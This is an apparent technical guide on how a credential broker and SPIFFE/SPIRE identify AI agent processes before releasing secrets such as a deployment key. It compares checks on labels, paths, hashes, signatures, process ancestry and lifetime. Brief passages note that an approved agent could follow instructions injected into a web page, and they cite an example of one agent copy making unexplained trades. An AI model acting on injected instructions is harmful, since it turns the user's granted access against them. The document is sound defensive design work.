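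OpenClaw's 2026 release similarly limits each approval to the exact request, command, session and person that received it. OpenClaw cautions that its new user roles are meant for people who share one trusted installation, and that these roles do not isolate hostile users from each other.

Neither product can control everything an agent does with the access it receives. Once 1Password has signed Claude in to a website, Claude can act inside the user's account, and 1Password leaves Claude's behaviour there to Anthropic's safeguards. If a page on the website contains injected instructions, Claude could follow them without making another request to 1Password.

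## Combining the evidence in one access decision

The broker in the running example can recognise the build agent by its signature, connect deploy.sh to the agent through the process tree, and recognise this morning's session by its audit token. To combine these facts, it has to store some for months and others only while the agent runs.

### A lasting policy and a short approval

The broker keeps two records. The *policy* covers one program from one publisher and lasts until the user or an administrator removes it. The *approval* covers a single running process.

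| | Policy | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Programs with the identifier com.example.agent and Team ID EXAMPLE123 | PID 4120, version 7301 |
| User | 501 | 501 |
| Resource | The deployment key | The deployment key |
| What it permits | The program may ask the user for an approval | The process may receive the key |
| When it ends | When someone removes it | At 12:00, or earlier if the process exits |

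The principal in the policy is the publisher, and the principal in the approval is one session. The broker needs both, because with the policy alone it would give the key to every copy of the agent, and without a policy it would have no stored requirement to test a new process against, so the user would have to judge each one unaided. With both, the user chooses the publisher carefully once and then decides only whether each session should have the key.

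Open Sesame's *Agent Identity* describes a similar division in software that controls which programs on a machine may read stored secrets. Open Sesame registers each agent with a fixed set of permissions, such as reading secrets whose names begin with "ci/". When an agent connects, Open Sesame gets the agent's PID and user ID from the kernel and can add a hash of the agent's program file. If a person delegates permissions to the agent, the session gets only those that are also in the registration. The delegation has a time limit, and the agent must renew it at set intervals. Open Sesame also records whether an agent is a person, an AI or a background service, but treats this as a description and "not a trust tier".

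### The decision step by step

On a Mac, the broker can handle each request for the deployment key as follows:

1. It gets the sender's audit token from the kernel, using the message that contains the request.
2. It uses the token to find the running code and tests that code against the requirement in the policy.
3. If the caller is a shell or a helper, it tests the caller's parent in the same way and continues upwards until a process passes. If it meets a program on the way that it does not expect there, it asks the user.
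4. It checks that the policy includes this user and this resource.
5. It looks for an unexpired approval for the process that passed the test, with the same user and resource.
6. It allows the request if both records match. It asks the user if the policy matches but the approval is missing or out of date. If no policy matches, it refuses.
7. Before it provides the key, it confirms that the caller still exists and is running the same program. It then logs the decision and the evidence, with the agent label as the requester's own description.

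On Linux, the broker uses a pidfd instead of the audit token. It also replaces the signature test with a check of the path and hash, unless the system can verify publishers.

The first step has to start from the message rather than a PID. Apple's Kevin Elliott explains on the company's developer forum that macOS has no obvious function for turning a PID into an audit token because the PID may already belong to another process.

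In the sixth step, the broker refuses unknown programs instead of asking the user about them. If it asked, any program on the machine could trigger prompts until the user carelessly approved one. The user can still add a new agent by choosing its program in the broker's settings, so a request never creates a policy.

Some systems combine evidence into an overall judgment instead of requiring each step to succeed. Open Sesame, for example, combines the strength of the login, the time since the last authorisation and the number of delegations. This approach is flexible and suits low-value permissions, but it risks letting strong evidence about one thing make up for missing evidence about another. Even a good publisher's signature cannot replace an approval for the right copy of the agent.

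### Ten situations and six checks

The next table compares six brokers, each of which checks only one kind of evidence:

- The label broker checks for the name "build-agent".
- The path broker checks for the approved program's location, which is in a folder that only an administrator can change.
- The hash broker checks for the hash of the approved build.
- The signature broker checks the caller against the publisher's designated requirement.
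- The ancestry broker accepts a caller if it or any of its ancestors satisfies that requirement.
- The lifetime broker checks whether the caller has the approved process's audit token.

The requester sends the label "build-agent" in every row except the first. The user wants the release to continue after an update but has not approved any other copy of the agent. "Right" means the broker makes the decision the user wants.

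| Situation | Label | Path | Hash | Publisher signature | Ancestry | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changes its label | Wrong refusal | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| An administrator renames or moves the agent's file while it runs | Right | Wrong refusal | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| The vendor ships an update, and the agent restarts | Right | Right | Wrong refusal | Right | Right | Wrong refusal |
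| The agent runs deploy.sh, which asks for the key | Right | Wrong refusal | Wrong refusal | Wrong refusal | Right | Wrong refusal |
| The downloaded script copies the label | Wrong acceptance | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| The agent exits, and the downloaded script gets its PID | Wrong acceptance | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| The agent's process replaces its program with a shell | Wrong acceptance | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
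| The agent is a script under Node, and another Node script asks | Wrong acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Right |
| A second copy of the agent starts and asks | Wrong acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Right |
| The approved agent follows injected instructions | Wrong acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Wrong acceptance |

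A broker would refuse the genuine agent in the first four rows if it required all six facts, and would wrongly release the key in the last six rows if it accepted any one fact as sufficient. The step-by-step procedure does better because it uses the signature to recognise the program, ancestry to connect a script to it, and lifetime to recognise the session.

### Where the checks disagree

After an update, the path and signature brokers accept the agent, while the hash and lifetime brokers refuse it. The hash broker's refusal would be correct if someone had released the update with the publisher's stolen signing key. Under the procedure, the new version satisfies the policy but has no approval, so the user sees one prompt, which is reasonable for most agents. For a key that could damage a whole company, an administrator could add the hash to the policy and approve each release by hand.

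When deploy.sh asks for the key, only the ancestry broker makes the right decision for a good reason. The label broker also decides correctly, but it would accept any script that sent the name. The procedure accepts deploy.sh because the shell's parent is PID 4120, version 7301, but it would also accept a harmful installation script run by the approved agent. Until the publisher moves the request into a signed helper that only the agent can start, a cautious broker could prompt the user whenever a script requests the deployment key, even if the agent that started the script is already approved.

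The result in the row about a replaced program would be different on Linux, because a lifetime broker that relied on a pidfd would accept the shell. The broker therefore has to reread the path and the hash for every request, even from a process it has already approved.

When an agent runs under Node, process lifetime is the only check that separates it from other scripts. The broker can safely approve one process even when it cannot determine what kind of program it is, but it needs a reliable way to identify the process the user means, such as an audit token from a trusted launcher. The broker should not store a lasting policy for Node, since that would allow every Node script to request the key.

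Under the procedure, the second copy of the agent triggers a prompt, and the user has to recognise that it comes from the wrong copy. A prompt that shows only "build-agent, from EXAMPLE123" would be identical for both. The broker can help by showing when the process started, what started it, and that another copy already has approval.

No combination of the six checks detects injected instructions. The broker can limit the damage by granting a narrower permission instead of the key, such as permission to publish one named version once.

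The path column would contain more wrong acceptances if the agent were in the user's home folder instead of a protected one.

### SPIRE

The broker's decision is useful on one machine, but a service on another machine cannot query the first machine's kernel. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard that addresses this problem for running programs, which it calls *workloads*. SPIRE is its reference implementation. *AIP* (2026), a paper that proposes a separate identity protocol for agents, reports that Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production.

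SPIRE has a central server and a local service on each machine. (SPIRE's documentation calls the local service an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) As described by Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, a program gets its identity in this way:

1. An administrator registers an identity with the server, together with conditions, called *selectors*, that a program must meet to receive it.
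2. The local service starts and proves to the server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it typically presents an identity document, which the server checks with Amazon, as SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains. The server then sends it the entries for programs that may run there.
3. A program connects to the local service through a socket and asks for an identity.
4. The local service gets facts about the calling process from the kernel and compares them with the selectors.
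5. If they match, the local service creates a key, and the server issues a certificate that ties the key to the identity. By default, the certificate is valid for an hour.
6. The program presents the certificate to another machine, which verifies it using the public keys of the organisation that issued it.

The program cannot choose its identity at the third step, because SPIFFE defines the request for a certificate as an empty message. The standard also forbids the local service from requiring callers to log in. A program that has just started may have no secret to log in with, and storing one on the machine would give attackers another secret to steal. The service therefore has to identify the caller without the caller's cooperation, for example by examining the kernel's record of the socket.

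An entry for the build agent, adapted from the sample command in SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, could look like this:

```
spire-server entry create \
    -parentID spiffe://example.org/build-machine \
    -spiffeID spiffe://example.org/build-agent \
    -selector unix:uid:501 \
    -selector unix:path:/opt/example/agent \
    -selector unix:sha256:HASH
```

The parent ID specifies the machine, and HASH stands for the SHA-256 hash of the agent's file. SPIRE issues the identity only if the program matches every selector in the entry, according to Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE*. Real entries are often simpler. For example, one in HPE's *Enable Spire XName Validation Error* lists a helper program's user ID, group ID and path, but not its hash.

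Several entries can give the same identity, and a process needs to match only one of them, so the protection is only as strong as the loosest entry. If an administrator fixed an outage by adding a second entry for the build agent that contained only "unix:uid:501", the downloaded script would qualify too. Teleport, which sells access-management software, uses the same logic in its implementation, where a process must match every fact in a rule but needs to satisfy only one rule.

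SPIRE's selectors for ordinary Unix programs cover the user, groups, path and hash, but not the publisher's signature. The path and hash selectors are off by default. On Linux, SPIRE's local service probably needs to run as root or as the same user as the program to use them. Root is safer, because a user's other programs can more easily interfere with a service that runs as that user.

SPIRE does only part of what the broker does. It authenticates programs but leaves access rights to other software, according to Vega. The server that holds the deployment key would still need its own policy on what "spiffe://example.org/build-agent" may do. Teleport's *What SPIFFE Answers for Workload Identity and What It Doesn’t* criticises this omission and adds that SPIFFE cannot express that an agent is acting for Alice, with limited permission, for thirty minutes. Teleport sells a product that fills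 this gap, but its description of the gap matches Vega's.

The certificate can also remain valid after the process exits. If the build agent exits after five minutes, someone who has copied its key and certificate can still use them for up to 55 more minutes. The broker's approval ends sooner, but only because the broker is on the same machine and can detect the exit.

### When another program asks on the agent's behalf

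A trusted intermediary, such as a supervisor that starts agents, can use a SPIRE interface to request a certificate for a program it manages, either by describing the program or by supplying its PID. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* warns that if the intermediary describes the program, SPIRE issues the matching certificates without any check of its own. If the intermediary supplies a PID, SPIRE inspects the process, but the intermediary has to make sure that the PID does not pass to another process in the meantime, for instance by holding a pidfd.

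A newer SPIFFE interface removes the first option. Under its specification, servers must not trust information about a process "without independent verification". When the process ends, the server must stop serving certificates for it, and the intermediary must delete any it has received.

The broker in the running example should treat a supervisor in the same way. It can accept the supervisor's statement that PID 4187 belongs to the approved session, but it should get the signature, path and user ID directly from the operating system.

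### The cost of hashing a large program

Calculating a file's hash requires reading the whole file. SPIRE's *Agent plugin* documentation warns that malicious programs could make the local service do so much hashing that it cannot serve other programs. An administrator can limit the file size or turn hashing off, but there is no limit by default. Even with a limit, many small programs could cause the same problem.

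Suppose the service can hash 500 megabytes per second and an agent's file, which includes its own copy of a JavaScript runtime, is 250 megabytes. One inspection takes half a second, and a hundred take 50 seconds. According to SPIRE's documentation, an inspection fails if the service cannot gather the selectors that depend on the path, so a maximum file size below 250 megabytes might stop the genuine agent from getting any identity.

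SPIRE has since added experimental limits on how often a program can make requests. The service uses the inspection's results to decide which callers share a limit, so it can apply the limits only after the inspection. The limits can reduce other work, but not the hashing, which is already done by then.

A broker can avoid most of the work by checking the user ID and path first and hashing the file only if both match. If the approved path is in a protected folder, an impostor cannot put a huge file there. On a Mac, the broker rarely has to hash anything, because macOS already keeps the cdhash of each signed program it runs.

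### Copies that share one identity

If two copies of the build agent run on the same machine, both match the sample entry and receive the identity "spiffe://example.org/build-agent". A remote service cannot tell from this name which copy is making a request.

*Agent Identity and Access Management*, a post from the software company Solo.io, argues that the usual way of using SPIFFE is unsuitable for agents. In Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, the identity normally comes from an account that all copies of a program share. This works well for web services, whose copies are interchangeable. But agents act on what they have read and done before, so two copies of an agent can behave very differently.

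The post gives the example of a trading agent with four copies. Only one starts buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m., with valid credentials and within its permissions. The logs record only the shared identity, so an auditor cannot tell which copy made the trades.

The post's solution is to add an instance number to each identity, so that the copies' names end in "/instance/001", "/instance/002" and so on. According to the post, this makes access rules harder to write, because nobody can list in advance which identities will exist. If policy is separate from approval, an administrator can write the lasting policy for the part of the name that all copies share, while approvals and logs use the full name with its instance number.

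The instance number has to come from outside the running copy. Otsuka and colleagues note that someone can duplicate a container image or an API key indefinitely, with no cryptographic difference between the copies. If each copy chose its own instance number, the number would be another agent label. The local service or Kubernetes can assign it, since each can tell running copies apart.

Other proposals either do not rely on the program's identity or add a second credential to it. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) would give each agent instance its own certificate and a separate short-lived token for each class of action. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ties each tool call to the person who most recently authorised the session. This shows who is responsible for the action, but a person's name alone would not distinguish between two copies of an agent started by the same person.

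Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a working demonstration that uses two credentials. When Alice asks an agent called summarizer-tech to read a document, the service that runs the agent presents a SPIFFE certificate and a signed token stating that the agent is acting for Alice. The document service checks both, so a thief with only the token cannot use it, and a compromised service cannot invent a token for another user. Red Hat considered giving each user a SPIFFE certificate instead, but decided that SPIRE's registration system suits long-running programs better than people who log in and out.

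The demonstration also sensibly keeps an agent's label separate from its permissions. An administrator may call an agent "summarizer-hr", but the agent cannot read personnel documents until a separate policy grants access.

Solo.io's objection is strong for approvals and logs, because both need to refer to one running copy. It is weaker against SPIFFE itself, whose names can include an instance number. Unique identities also would not have stopped the 3 a.m. trades, since every copy had permission to make them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an OpenID Foundation paper, likewise observes that an agent's behaviour matters as well as its identity.

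The same paper notes that SPIRE depends on knowing and controlling the machines where programs run. *AIP* adds that SPIRE also needs its own servers and certificate authorities. A company can justify this setup for its build machines, but a developer with one laptop probably cannot.

### Agents without a publisher's signature

Many Linux agents, and some on other systems, have no publisher's signature that a broker can check, so the policy has to identify them by something else.

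If an administrator can install the agent, the simplest substitute is a protected path and a hash. A signed list of checksums, like the one Anthropic publishes for Claude Code, can remove most of the work of recording a new hash for each update. The administrator's update tool verifies the signature on the list, installs the new version and adds its hash to the policy. It should also remove old hashes so nobody can go back to a version with a known flaw.

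Another option is to give the agent its own user account. Suppose the build agent runs as user 701 while the developer remains user 501. The kernel attaches the user ID to every process the agent starts, so the broker can recognise deploy.sh without searching through parent processes. The ID stays the same after updates and also works for agents that run under Node. In SPIRE, the entry would need only one selector, "unix:uid:701", and the local service would not have to hash anything.

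This arrangement depends on who can start programs as user 701. If the developer's account may run any command as that user, the downloaded script can too, so the administrator should allow that account to start only the agent as user 701. Each agent also needs a separate account, because otherwise the broker could not tell two agents apart. The main inconvenience is that the agent can no longer open the developer's files automatically, so the developer has to share the project folder with it or give it a separate copy of the code.

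A container can separate agents in a similar way, and SPIRE can use a container's image ID as a selector. The image ID depends on the whole image, including the interpreter, the agent's script and its bundled packages, so it covers much more than the hash of Node does. It does not cover files that someone adds when starting the container, or anything the agent downloads later. Container labels are weaker evidence because whoever starts the container can choose them. On a typical installation of Docker, the most common container software, anyone who can start containers can also gain control of the machine, so the developer's ordinary programs should not be allowed to start containers.

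Each agent can have its own virtual machine for stronger separation. Teleport argues that an agent that decides its own actions needs this, and says its Beams product can start such a machine in about two seconds. A virtual machine uses more memory than a container, but a fault in the agent's environment is less likely to affect the rest of the computer.

When the agent runs in a separate account, container or virtual machine, the broker identifies the compartment a request comes from, not the program that sent it. Everything in the compartment can use the agent's access, so the user should keep other work out of it. The policy can cover the compartment, but the approval should still end when the agent exits.

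Some users can do none of this, because their agent is unsigned, sits in their home folder and runs under their own account. The broker can still approve a single process that a trusted launcher has started, and ask again for each new session. That is adequate for a test database password. It would be better to keep the deployment key off that machine and let a separate build server publish the release after a person has reviewed it.
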